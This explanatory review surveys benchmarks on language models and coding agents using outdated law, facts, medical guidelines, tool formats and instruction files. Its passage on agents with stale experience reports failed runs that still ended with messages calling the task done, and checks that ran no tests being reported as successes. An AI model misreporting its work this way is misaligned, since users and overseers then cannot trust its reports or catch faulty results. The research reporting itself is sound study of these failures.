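Legal systems have rules about which version of a law governs a case, so real judgments can supply the answers for a test of whether a model selects the right version. Under the principle of non-retroactivity, a new law generally doesn't apply to events before it took effect. Suppose two parties in China agreed a guarantee (a promise to pay someone else's debt) in 2016, and a Chinese court hears a dispute about it in 2023. In 2021, China replaced its separate statutes on contracts, property, inheritance and other civil matters with a single Civil Code. The earlier law generally still governs the guarantee, because the parties agreed it before the Code took effect.

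Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, use this example to introduce a benchmark of cases from before and after the reform. They note that the date of the events doesn't always determine which law applies. The Code can apply to earlier events if it protects people's rights better or fills a gap in the old law. If the parties signed a contract before 2021 but disagree about later work under it, the Code governs that disagreement. A model therefore has to work out which event matters legally instead of just taking the earliest date in the file.

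### Scoring a choice of law

The benchmark contains 51,956 civil judgments that Chinese courts issued between 2022 and 2024. The courts cited the earlier statutes in half of them and the Code in the other half. Huang and colleagues gave each model the facts of a case and the plaintiff's claims, without the court's reasoning, and asked which legal provisions should apply. They took the court's citations as the correct answer.

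They treat the old and new versions of a provision as one provision with two possible versions. The score for a case is

score = C / U

where U is the number of provisions that the court, the model or both selected, and C is the number that the model selected in the same version as the court. Suppose the court applied the old versions of provisions 1, 2 and 3. The model cites the old version of provision 1, the Code's version of provision 2, and provision 4, which is irrelevant. Then U is 4, C is 1 and the score is 25%. If the model had cited provisions 1, 2 and 3 in the Code's version, it would have scored zero despite finding every relevant rule.

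A low score can therefore mean that the model chose the wrong provisions or the wrong versions of them. Comparing scores on the two halves of the benchmark helps separate these errors, because a model that is only bad at finding provisions should do badly on both halves.

| Model | Old-law cases | New-law cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 23.7% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14.8% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.5% | 84.3% |
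| LegalOne-8B | 9.3% | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.2% | 74.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 8.0% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-80B | 2.8% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.0% | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.4% | 82.0% |

All nine models scored above 70% on new-law cases and below 25% on old-law cases, including LegalOne-8B, a model trained specifically on legal data. Claude Opus 4.6 had the second-highest score on new law and the lowest on old law. On a benchmark of only recent disputes, it would have looked like one of the most reliable models.

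Huang and colleagues also sorted the errors by type, weighting them so that cases with many applicable laws didn't dominate. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of the weighted errors were citations of the Code where an earlier statute governed. The reverse mistake never exceeded 14%. In the remaining errors, the model missed a law without citing any version of it.

Newer models do better but still have a large gap. The table shows each model at the reasoning setting that gave its best old-law score.

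| Model | Old-law cases | New-law cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 36.0% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32.3% | 71.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.9% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0% | 73.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 9.4% | 71.9% |

Part of the improvement may come from citing old law more often in every kind of case. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from no reasoning to low reasoning effort, its old-law score rose from 12.4% to 40.6%, but its new-law score fell from 78.8% to 68.8%. If the model had only shifted its default towards old law, the loss should have been about as large as the gain. The gain was nearly three times the loss, so reasoning probably also helped it tell the two kinds of case apart. More effort didn't help further, and at the maximum setting the old-law score was down to 32.9%.

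### Recognising a version without applying it

To check whether the models failed on old-law cases because they didn't know the old statutes, Huang and colleagues wrote a 50-question attribution test. Each question quoted a provision and asked whether it came from the Civil Code or the corresponding earlier statute. For example, both the Code and the earlier Succession Law let someone inherit the share of a parent who died before the estate's owner. The Succession Law allowed this only for descendants of the owner's children, and the Code extended it to children of the owner's brothers and sisters.

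The models answered 88% to 100% of these questions correctly, where guessing would give 50%. They also scored above 80% on 16 questions about the rules for choosing between the Code and earlier law, such as which one applies to a dispute over events from before 2021. So the models could usually identify which version a provision came from and the rule for choosing between versions, yet they applied the wrong version in most old-law cases.

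However, the attribution test was easier than the cases. Legal experts had picked provisions with major changes, whereas much of the Code repeats the earlier statutes. The test also gave the models the text and only two options to choose from, while in a real case they had to recall the relevant provisions.

*LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test of what models know about Chinese statutes. Models had to identify which version of a named statute was in force on a given date. GPT-5.4 was right 60.0% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 59.5%, and reasoning changed either score by less than 1.5 percentage points. Reasoning helped much more when models only had to judge whether a particular version was in force on a given date, raising GPT-5.4's score from 66.9% to 90.8%.

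Most of the wrong answers to the harder question were wrong only in the label that identifies the version. When GPT-5.4 without reasoning made this mistake, it left the label out in about 60% of cases. The test may therefore understate what the models know, but it shows that high scores on a two-option test don't guarantee that a model can name the right version unaided.

### Reminding models about dates

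If models know the relevant law but don't use it, a reminder should help. Huang and colleagues tried two hints. In the weak one, they told the model to pay attention to the timing of events, the law's effect over time and retroactivity, but didn't say how to choose a version. In the strong one, they added that new law generally doesn't apply to earlier events and listed the main exceptions. The table gives the old-law scores for models with reasoning turned on.

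| Model | No hint | Weak hint | Strong hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, low effort | 8.2% | 44.4% | 45.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.2% | 39.4% | 43.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 8.0% | 33.7% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-80B | 2.8% | 38.6% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.0% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14.8% | 33.0% | 32.3% |
| LegalOne-8B | 9.3% | 28.0% | 29.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.4% | 11.3% | 15.6% |

At high effort, the weak hint also raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 13.5% to 47.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 gained much less than the others.

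Models that answered without reasoning gained little or got worse. The non-reasoning versions of DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, Qwen3-80B and Qwen3-235B stayed at or below 8% even with the strong hint. Without a hint, the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-30B scored 29.2%, the highest of any original model, but the strong hint cut its score to 16.4%. Huang and colleagues don't explain this exception.

Without a hint, reasoning often improved scores little. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed between 1.4% and 2.6% at every effort level, and Gemini 3.1 Pro between 13.1% and 14.6%. GPT-5.4 did improve, from 2.1% with no reasoning to 23.7% at high effort. Old-law scores were also almost unrelated to models' results on three general reasoning tests, with rank correlations of 0.15 to 0.19. With a hint, the correlations rose to between 0.46 and 0.76, although they rest on only 10 to 13 model configurations. Strong reasoning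 seems to help with this task only once something prompts the model to consider the date.

The weak hint gave the models almost no legal information, so its large effect is good evidence that they had knowledge they were not using. But Huang and colleagues tested the hints only on old-law cases. A model that responded to the word "retroactivity" by citing old law in every case would also have improved. Testing the same hints on new-law cases would show how much of the gain came from better judgement and how much from citing old law more often.

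The researchers also looked for signs that the hints made models reconsider. They measured entropy, the uncertainty in a model's prediction of the next token, wherever the model mentioned a law or a law's period of effect in its reasoning. With two possible continuations, entropy is 0.69 if they are equally likely and 0.06 if one has a probability of 99%. The strong hint raised Qwen3-30B's average entropy from 0.32 to 0.46 and its score from 2% to 45%. Entropy also rose in the other three models tested, but by much less.

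Huang and colleagues suggest that the models had been settling on the new law too quickly. That is plausible, but a hint about retroactivity also gives a model more laws and dates to mention, which could raise entropy at those points without changing how the model weighs them.

The exact scores depend on how the researchers ran the models. With the weak hint, Qwen3-235B scored 33.0% through an online service and 52.4% on the researchers' own computers. The hint raised scores by a large amount in both experiments, so the finding that it helps is more reliable than the size of the gain.

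### Why models favour the newer law

Models trained on web data often predict old copies of Wikipedia best because their training data contains so many of them. The preference for the Civil Code is instead for the newer law, and Huang and colleagues don't establish its cause.

Frequency could still explain this. Lawyers, courts and journalists have written a great deal about the Code, and it repeats many of the earlier rules, so discussions of those rules may now usually cite the Code. Nobody has counted how often each law appears in the models' training data. The Code also has a single name that fits almost any civil dispute, whereas the researchers list nine statutes that came before it. If a model gives several of those nine similar probabilities, "Civil Code" could be its most probable answer.

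Post-training may also teach models to prefer current law, since people usually ask an assistant about the law as it stands and developers train models to give helpful answers. Huang and colleagues mention reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good answers, as a possible cause that they didn't test. Two versions of Qwen3-30B had different post-training, and the reasoning version scored 2.0% on old-law cases while the other scored 29.2%, which suggests that post-training could have an effect.

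Some models may treat recent text as more relevant. Fang and colleagues added invented publication dates to passages without changing the content, and language models that ranked the passages by relevance moved the apparently newer ones up. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) cite this result in *Asking For An Old Friend*, their study of German law, which also found a bias towards newer provisions.

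Prior and colleagues built a benchmark of 312 questions that mention dates only as part of a story. In one, a German police officer stops a driver in March 2017 and orders a blood sample without asking a judge, although one is available. The order was unlawful at the time. Since August 2017, police have been able to order such samples themselves in drink-driving cases, so a model that applies the current rule gets the answer wrong. Even the most capable models they tested often made this error. Web search did not reliably fix it and showed the same bias toward current law.

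They kept these questions separate from those about amendments made after a model's training cutoff. In one of the latter, a tenant emails an objection to an eviction in February 2025, a month after email objections became legally valid. Models without access to the new text did very badly on such questions, as one would expect when their knowledge is out of date. The opposite error on the 2017 case needs a different explanation, because the current rule had been in force for years before the models' training ended.

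The German study makes it less likely that the bias is peculiar to China's reform, which was unusually large. In the Chinese benchmark, a model may also lose marks for a defensible answer, because courts don't always cite every provision that could apply. To limit costs, the researchers drew only 100 cases from each half in each of four runs, so each model was tested on at most 800 of the 51,956 judgments. Sampling chance is still unlikely to explain the main result, because even the newer models have gaps of at least 25 points.

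An even split between old and new law helps with diagnosis but doesn't show how often the problem arises in practice. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of 1,670 questions from three Thai courts, gives a rough idea for one collection of legal questions. Thailand had at some point amended 25% of the sections cited in the project's earlier benchmark, but only 2.3% of the citations in one part of that benchmark no longer matched the current text after two years. A lawyer relying on a model that always used current law might therefore see many correct answers before a wrong one.

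### Facts that changed

Models can also give an old fact in place of a newer one. *When Facts Change* (Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues, 2025) introduces evolveQA, a benchmark built from three frequently updated sources: Amazon Web Services (AWS) announcements, Microsoft Azure announcements, and World Health Organization reports on disease outbreaks. One question is how many AWS regions support Kendra, a search service. The documents give 4, 5 and 7 at different times, and only the latest number counts as correct.

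The full benchmark has 922 questions. For each of 12 models, the researchers used only documents from before its stated training cutoff, which reduces the role of stale knowledge. They also wrote about 1,200 control questions on unchanged facts from the same sources. The table shows the results for GPT-5 mini, which had the highest accuracy on changed facts in all three areas.

| Source | Changed facts: correct | Changed facts: outdated | Changed facts: other errors | Unchanged facts: correct |
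|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 29.6% | 42.9% | 27.4% | 55.4% |
| Azure | 29.5% | 45.3% | 25.3% | 49.8% |
| WHO | 50.6% | 30.8% | 18.6% | 71.4% |

Most models scored between 6 and 31 points lower on changed facts than on unchanged ones. The main exceptions were two small models on the Azure questions, which did badly on both. Across all models, 23% to 55% of the answers were outdated.

Nakshatri and colleagues then gave each model the same questions in multiple-choice form. On questions that models had previously answered with outdated information, they now chose the current answer 45% of the time for AWS, 41% for Azure and 32% for the WHO reports. The researchers conclude that models often have the current fact but fail to recall it. Guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time, so some of these successes could be luck, and the AWS result supports the conclusion better than the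 WHO result does.

Adding the current date to the prompt generally didn't help, whereas naming the exact topic raised accuracy by up to 11 points. The date may not help much if the training text seldom links it to the fact, as could easily happen with a cloud service's limits. Dates seem to help more with questions about who holds a public position. According to *ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark built on Vietnam's administrative reform of 2025, a study of four open-weight models found that in 4.1% to 10.3% of the changes examined, a model could recall the newer holder of a position but still gave the older one a higher score. Starting the prompt with the date put the newer holder first in 61% to 81% of those cases.

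The evolveQA results are compatible with the legal ones. In evolveQA the latest answer was always the correct one, so a model would never have lost marks for preferring new information too strongly. The benchmark also contains some noise. When the researchers checked 100 questions by hand, 80% met all their quality standards and about 92% had a correct reference answer.

In *EvolveBench*, Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested errors in both directions by giving models a passage from the wrong time. They took facts about countries, companies, athletes and organisations from Wikidata, a public database, and had GPT-4o write the passages. In one example, the question asks who was president of the United States in July 2007, but the passage describes Donald Trump's election victory in November 2024. In the opposite condition, the question is about the present and the passage is out of date.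 The table compares accuracy with and without the misleading passage.

| Model | Question about the past, newer passage | Question about the present, older passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.0% → 57.3% | 70.5% → 61.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3% → 61.2% | 68.5% → 60.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.4% → 10.8% | 53.1% → 42.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 55.5% → 26.6% | 54.7% → 38.8% |
| Phi-4 | 47.8% → 10.0% | 51.0% → 42.7% |

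On average, these models lose 48% of their original accuracy when given newer passages and 18% when given older ones. Zhu and colleagues conclude that models are better at noticing that a passage is out of date than that it is too recent for the question. An assistant asked about the November 2025 dinner would face the harder problem if it retrieved only the 2026 expense policy.

Dates in the newer passages helped GPT-4o avoid repeating them. When the researchers removed the dates, the share of its answers that repeated the passage rose from 15% to 40%. Passages found by searching Wikipedia did less harm than those written by GPT-4o, probably because many were off topic and easier to ignore. All 15 models in the full study are now old, so the difference between the two directions is more informative than the percentages.

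### Revised medical guidelines

Doctors sometimes need an old guideline, for instance to judge whether a past treatment was appropriate at the time. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents 721 multiple-choice questions about differences between old and new editions of clinical guidelines. Each question offers as answers the current recommendation, an outdated one, two wrong ones and "I don't know".

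GPT-5 was right 79.7% of the time when the question named the year of the current edition, but only 37.7% of the time when the researchers changed the year to that of the older edition. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 27.4%. Giving GPT-5 medical search tools raised its accuracy on older editions to 51.9%.

Guan and colleagues also asked models whether they agreed with the old and new recommendations as of each year from 2000 to 2026. A model that knew the history would switch from the old to the new in the year of the revision. GPT-5 did so for only 3.6% of the guideline pairs. For 12.7%, it endorsed the new recommendation in every year, including the years before its release, and for most of the rest its answers changed irregularly. The standard is strict, because a few stray answers out of the 54 for each pair could break the pattern. But the preference for current guidelines on questions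 about earlier years matches the results from Chinese and German law.

In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 revisions to medical guidelines. Each prompt contained the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline. Another model judged whether each answer reflected the change, was clinically correct, and included everything the revision required. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the revisions but fully incorporated only 77.9%.

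Qwen3-4B, the model studied most closely, failed to fully incorporate the update in 41.5% of its answers. It more often left out a detail or misstated how strong the recommendation was than used old advice. Only 5.9% of its answers kept outdated content, and 4.5% mixed old and new advice. Most of the failures were therefore different from the gap between attribution and selection, although the overall result looks like that gap. Telling the model to prioritize the update reduced outdated content to 4.3% and mixed advice to 2.7%, but barely changed the rate of full incorporation.

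Outdated advice remained in 10.7% of answers when the update changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation, compared with 3.0% when it added a new one. This fits the idea that a small change to an existing rule is easy to miss. However, models were more likely to fully incorporate revisions that shared more words with the old text, and sharing more words didn't make them significantly more likely to keep outdated advice. Similar wording may be less of a problem when the prompt clearly labels which version is old.

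GPT-4o appeared to follow some medical guidelines published after its release. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) traces part of this to recommendations that the new editions had kept from earlier ones. Only questions about changed recommendations can show which edition a model is using.

A benchmark's answer key can be out of date. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, trained a small Qwen model on current cancer guidelines. Its accuracy on lung cancer cases rose from 44.8% to 58.4% when graded against an up-to-date answer key. On an older benchmark, whose lung cancer answers were largely outdated, its score fell from 32.7% to 23.2%. Judged by the older benchmark alone, the training would seem to have made the model worse.

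### Passages that differ from the remembered copy

A model might also read a revised document less accurately because it learned an earlier copy during training. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, looked for this effect in six sets of reading questions based on Wikipedia. They used the site's edit history to find other versions of each passage that still contained the answer. They measured how similar each version was to the text on the same subject in a model's training data, on a scale where 1 means nearly identical in meaning. This comparison required public training data, so they tested eight small open models.

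Accuracy generally fell as passages became less similar to the training text. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one version of OLMo 2 answered 71.1% correctly when similarity was between 0.9 and 1, but 12.5% when it was between 0.1 and 0.2. Averaged over all models and question sets, accuracy dropped by about 6.6 points for each 0.1 fall in similarity. The decline was slower on questions that required combining several facts. People's accuracy on a sample of the same questions did not consistently decline, so the edits had probably not made the passages harder to understand.

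A score of 12.5% on yes-or-no questions is far worse than guessing, probably because of how Wu and colleagues selected the questions. They removed every question that a model could answer correctly without the passage, leaving only those it got wrong. A model that ignored the passage and repeated its earlier answers would score close to zero, so the low score suggests that the model made little use of unfamiliar passages.

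That is a different fault from mixing up two versions. The edited passages still supported the original answers, so recalling the old copy would not normally have led a model to a wrong one. Accuracy also fell most on passages that had little in common with the training text. The models read most accurately when a passage closely matched that text, as a new edition of an expense policy would if only one figure had changed. To test for source confusion, researchers would need to edit passages so that the answer changes but almost nothing else does, then count how often the model gives the answer from the copy it saw in training.

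## Agents working from outdated instructions, documentation and experience

An agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a file reader or a calendar service, gets the result and decides on the next step. Models in most benchmarks have to answer from memory or from the passages they receive, but an agent can usually look up the current version. It often doesn't, because its context already contains an answer that used to be right.

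A coding agent relies on several kinds of text that do not automatically change when the project, file or service they describe changes. It typically starts each session by loading an instruction file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, in which the project's developers list test commands, folders and procedures. Each tool call adds a result, such as the contents of a file at that moment. Many systems also save notes and scripts from earlier sessions so that the agent can repeat what worked.

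### Past success with a tool that has changed

An agent with experience of a tool can do worse than one with none. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built small calendar, task and mail services, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, one version of the calendar listed participants in a field called `attendees`, and the other used `guests`. Other pairs replaced an event's end time with its length, renamed the priority levels, or changed what the same priority numbers meant, so that 1 was the highest priority in one version and the lowest in the other.

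An agent completed a task on one version of a service, then received a similar task in the same conversation. In some runs the service stayed the same, and in others the researchers switched it to the other version without telling the agent. For comparison, some agents got only the second task. The researchers tested each switch in both directions, so a general preference for one field name can't explain the results. The tool definition, which describes a tool's inputs to the agent, always matched the running version. The agent could also search the current documentation and read back what the service had stored.

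The service gave no error when an agent used the old form. If the agent sent `attendees` to the version that expected `guests`, the service stored an event without participants. Some real services behave similarly. Xu and colleagues cite SilentProbe, a test in which four of five live services ignored a field they didn't recognise.

The table shows how often the second task succeeded, averaged over six models.

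| What changed, and where the agent could find it | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field or value, in the documentation only | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| Field or value, also in the tool definition | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Meaning of a number, in the documentation only | 88% | 100% | 42% |
| Meaning of a number, not documented | 63% | 100% | 23% |

In the last row, the documentation was incomplete. It gave the range of a value, such as priority 1 to 4, but not which end was highest. The user's first request explained the numbering for the version then running, but the second didn't. Agents without experience had to guess or experiment. For example, they always succeeded when January was month 1, but only 40% of the time when it was month 0.

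Only some of the failures are source confusion. When the tool definition listed `guests` and the agent wrote `attendees`, both versions were in its context and it used the wrong one. When the new field appeared only in documentation that the agent never opened, the agent failed because its knowledge was out of date, and one search would have fixed that.

When only the documentation listed the fields, every agent without experience searched it before writing anything, compared with 1% of those with outdated experience. Agents were also about as likely to cite the earlier task in their reasoning when it was out of date as when it was valid. Apparently, nothing about an earlier success shows agents that it is out of date, much as nothing in a human memory shows where it came from.

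Agents that recovered from using the old form nearly always did so by checking the result. When the tool definition matched the running version, 94 of the 97 runs that used the old form and then read back the stored record succeeded, compared with one of the 184 that used it and didn't read the record back. Qwen3.8-Flash checked every write and corrected all its errors in these tests, while MiniMax-M3 never checked and succeeded 5% of the time. With complete documentation, 347 of 348 failed runs ended with a message reporting the task as done, so users would seldom have learned of the failures from the agents.

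More experience made the problem worse. Success after a change fell from 46% with one earlier task to 33% with three and 26% with ten, much as accuracy fell when lists contained more old values. Storing the experience outside the conversation helped somewhat. For tasks that depended on something the user had said earlier, success after a change was 47% with the earlier task still in the conversation, 72% with a memory file the agent had written, and 61% with a saved script and note. When the experience was still valid, success was at least 91% in every case.

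Xu and colleagues compare this behaviour with the Einstellung effect, in which people who have learned one way to solve a problem keep using it when a simpler way is available. They don't claim the two have the same cause.

### Noticing a change and acting on it

If agents repeat old calls only because nothing indicates that the calls may be outdated, a short reminder should be enough to fix this. Xu and colleagues tested several additions, always with an agent whose experience was out of date. In the table, "system prompt" means the standing text at the start of a conversation.

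| Addition | Success, complete documentation | Success, incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 23% |
| Version number and update notice in the tool descriptions | 50% | not tested |
| Instruction in the system prompt to read the documentation first | 29% | not tested |
| The same instruction beside the request | 99% | 25% |
| Documentation itself in the system prompt | 54% | not tested |
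| Documentation itself beside the request | 99% | not tested |
| Instruction to check the stored result | 91% | 69% |
| Service returns the stored record after each write | 79% | not tested |

The instruction to read the documentation gave the worst result when it was in the system prompt, where agents followed it in 98% of the earlier tasks but only 4% of the final ones. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash brought up searching again but did not do it, writing, "I already know the format from the previous search." The same instruction gave one of the best results when it was beside the final request, where every agent searched.

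The system-prompt version did worse than no instruction at all, possibly because it led agents to read the old version's documentation during the earlier task, which put a second outdated source in the conversation. Success fell most for changed fields and values, from 49% to 26%. Without the instruction, agents had rarely opened the documentation in the earlier task for two of those three changes. Xu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

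The weak effect of the update notice may also be partly due to its position, because even the full documentation raised success only to 55% when it was in a tool description. But position isn't the whole explanation, because the instruction to check results was also in the system prompt in the tests with complete documentation, and it worked. Each write produces a new result to check, whereas an agent that has read the documentation once may treat a second reading as unnecessary.

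Some agents noticed a change but didn't act on it. In one run, the agent remarked that the tool definition no longer listed `duration_minutes`, then used that field anyway, saying, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same." Even when the service returned the stored record after each write, 77 runs failed. In 59 of them, the agent received a record containing the error and didn't write again. Models tested on Chinese law showed a similar gap between recognising a version and applying it. Few runs include a remark this explicit, though, so it's unclear how many agents ignored the change and how many never noticed it.

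Reading can't help when the documentation lacks the answer. When the documentation was incomplete, the instruction beside the request again made every agent search, but success rose only from 23% to 25%. Checking the result raised success to 69% but took 10.6 model calls per task, compared with 3.1 for agents whose experience was still valid. Even when agents' experience was still valid and the documentation was complete, the instruction to read first increased model calls from 2.9 to 3.6 and input text by 40%.

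Researchers can miss the problem if they write the agent's history themselves. Xu and colleagues replaced the agent's own earlier task with a hand-written one that included a check of the result. Agents copied the check along with the outdated call, so they succeeded 88% of the time after a change, compared with 58% without the check.

The services were small, each change affected one detail, and the agents ran in a simple loop without the planning or checking steps that some products add. None of the six models is among the strongest of late 2026. The best current agents may therefore do better than these percentages. But the comparisons between conditions used the same tasks and models, and the tests with complete documentation mostly followed a plan registered in advance.

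### Instruction files that point to old paths

Instruction files become outdated differently from an agent's experience, because developers rather than the agent write them, and they write them for every future session. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier study by Treude and Baltes flagged possibly outdated references to code in the instruction files of 23% of 356 software projects.

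Mehtiyev and colleagues examined three outdated lines in real projects. The line in pyflow, a tool for analysing Python programs, gave a test command for a folder that had moved. The line in aghub was a step in a procedure for adding a component, and the one in cog gave the location of a piece of code. Each line was correct until the developers moved the code. The developers then edited each file containing one of these lines between 2 and 13 times without correcting the line.

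The researchers wrote 22 bug-fixing tasks and ran each one with the line left as it was, corrected, or removed. The agents were Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, working in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. The researchers ran each combination five to seven times, for a total of 732 runs. The table shows the number of runs in which the agent executed, read or wrote something at the old path.

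| Line | Outdated | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Procedure | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Code location | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The differences between the rows come largely from the tasks. Fixing a bug in pyflow ends with running the tests, so nearly every agent needed the test command. None of the cog tasks required the file that the outdated line named. In aghub, agents went to the old folder in 39 of 40 runs when the bug report described only the general area of the fault. When the report named the faulty function, Haiku went there in 4 of 20 runs and Sonnet in 12 of 20, although the report also gave Sonnet the function's current location. Those 12 runs come closest to source confusion, since the agent had both locations in its context and searched the old one. Three outdated lines from three projects are too few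 to show whether agents generally trust commands more than locations.

The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whichever version of the line they had. The outdated line added little work. Sonnet averaged 7.8 tool calls per task with the outdated test command and 5.8 with the corrected one, though that difference is uncertain given the number of comparisons. There was no clear difference in the other cases, partly because Haiku's runs varied so much.

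In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, the first check after the fix ran no tests but was reported as a success. A count of calls doesn't show this more worrying effect. The command failed because it found no folder, but the agents had passed its output through a program that shortens long text, and the system reported that program's success instead. The agents usually noticed and ran the right tests within a few calls. On a harder task, or with a less careful agent, a check that runs no tests could let a faulty fix through.

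No agent corrected an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. Of the 133 runs that used an old path, 130 later reached the current one, but only 21 mentioned the mismatch in their final message, and none suggested correcting the file. The users had asked for a bug fix, so leaving the file alone was defensible. But the next agent would still read the same outdated line, and the developers would usually have no reason to look for it.

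Correcting the line worked better than deleting it. Without the line, agents in aghub guessed the old folder from the structure of the code in 20 runs, and Sonnet needed as many calls to test its work in pyflow as it did with the wrong command. Some projects try to write instructions that won't become outdated. For example, verl-omni's *Editing Agent Instructions* asks contributors to describe what to search for instead of giving a path that may change, and to give the command that produces a setting instead of the setting itself.

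An outdated path fails when an agent tries it, but an outdated rule about how to write code may not cause an error. Mehtiyev and colleagues describe an experiment by X. Xu and W. Wu with 40 Python projects in which the instruction file specified one style and the existing code used another. Coding agents followed the file in 90.1% of the choices scored. Adding one sentence that told them to put the existing code first reversed this tendency. That sentence would be wrong for a project whose developers had just adopted a new style and written it into the file, because the existing code would then be the older version.

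### Tool results overtaken by changes

Material in the context can also go out of date while an agent is still working. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) gives the example of an agent that maintains an online shop's code. The agent reads a configuration file that sets the free-shipping threshold at 100. Someone else then lowers the threshold to 50. When a user asks whether an order of 60 qualifies, the agent answers no, because the file's old contents are still in its context. The paper defines a tool result as stale if it remains in the context but rereading the source would give something different.

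They tested this with 40 questions from HotpotQA, a collection in which each answer depends on facts from several documents. They altered one or more facts in the files before the agent began, then restored the original text as soon as the agent had read the altered version. The correct answer was the one in the restored files. Each model answered all 40 questions correctly when nothing changed. The table shows how many each model answered correctly under four ways of handling a change.

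| Model | No signal | Alert | Forced comparison | Concord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 26 | 36 | 40 |
| GLM 5.2 | 15 | 23 | 31 | 40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 | 31 | 38 | 40 |

The alert was a line in the next tool result that named the changed file. The forced comparison made the agent view the old and new text side by side before answering. Concord, the researchers' own system, records which file each tool result came from. If the file changes slightly, Concord replaces the old text in the context. After a larger change, it removes the old result and requires the agent to reread the file.

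The alert worked mainly when it led the agent back to the file. GLM 5.2 was right in 17 of the 18 cases where it read a file after an alert, and in 6 of the other 22. The model chose whether to read again, so this isn't a controlled result, but it agrees with *Experience Rot*, in which an update notice did little unless the agent then looked something up. The forced comparison recovered more answers than the alert but used about 54% more text with GLM 5.2. Concord used less text than any of the alternatives, but not less than a run in which nothing changed.

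A perfect score on 40 constructed questions does not guarantee one elsewhere. The prototype detects only changes made through one editing tool, so it would miss an edit from another program. It also does not change any summary or plan that the agent has already based on the old text. The restored facts were real, so the models may have recalled some from training, which would inflate the scores without any signal.

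Replacing old text works only for questions about the present. To explain a delivery charge on an order placed before the change, the agent would need the old threshold. A system could keep it by marking each result with the dates when it applied.

### Warnings to coding agents

Some software maintainers now warn coding agents that what they learned in training may be outdated. HeroUI (2026), a library of ready-made web page parts such as buttons and cards, publishes a guide for coding agents with the heading "CRITICAL: v3 Only - Ignore v2 Knowledge". Version 3 changed how programmers write many of the library's components, and a fuller copy of the guide shows the old forms under "DO NOT USE" and the new ones under "USE THIS". HeroUI's *CLI* page also describes a command that adds an index of the current documentation to a project's AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md.

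Other maintainers of such libraries do similar things. Kaelig Deloumeau-Prigent's field study *State of AI in Design Systems* covers how teams "coerce the models into staying on system", according to Smashing Magazine's *Smashing Newsletter* (2026).

These warnings are good evidence that maintainers believe agents mix up versions often enough to be worth correcting. They don't show how often this happens or whether the warnings help, and HeroUI's guide gives no figures for either. They also don't show whether a model that makes this mistake knows both versions or never learned the new one.

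The maintainers of Next.js, a framework for building websites, ran a small test. Version 16 replaced a file called `middleware.ts` with one called `proxy.ts`. They asked agents to log every request to a site, without mentioning either file, and tried three wordings of the instruction in the project's file. Next.js' *Improve agents-md prompt to force doc retrieval* reports that agents passed 0% of the time when asked to prefer the documentation over training knowledge, and about 20% to 40% of the time when ordered to read the documentation. When the instruction said "What you remember about Next.js is WRONG for this project", they passed six times out of six.

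Six passes are compatible with a true pass rate as low as 54% at the usual 95% confidence level. The maintainers attribute the result to "psychological doubt", an explanation they didn't test. The successful wording also included instructions to stop and to search the documentation before any task, so the word "wrong" may not be the only cause.

A larger test by Vercel, the company behind Next.js, shows how much the choice of task matters. In *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, agents without documentation passed 53% of tests on new features. Giving them a "skill", a package of documentation they could choose to open, left the rate at 53%, and in 56% of cases they never opened it. Putting an index of the documentation in AGENTS.md raised the rate to 100%. The index came with a request to prefer documentation, and agents given the same request scored 0% when the prompt gave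 no hint of the feature involved.

Vercel's success with standing instructions seems to conflict with *Experience Rot*, in which an instruction in the system prompt reduced success to 29%. Timing probably explains much of the difference. Agents in *Experience Rot* followed the instruction on their first task but dropped it on the second, after succeeding once. Vercel's tests, as described, start from a new task, so they can't show whether an agent would keep consulting the index through a long session.

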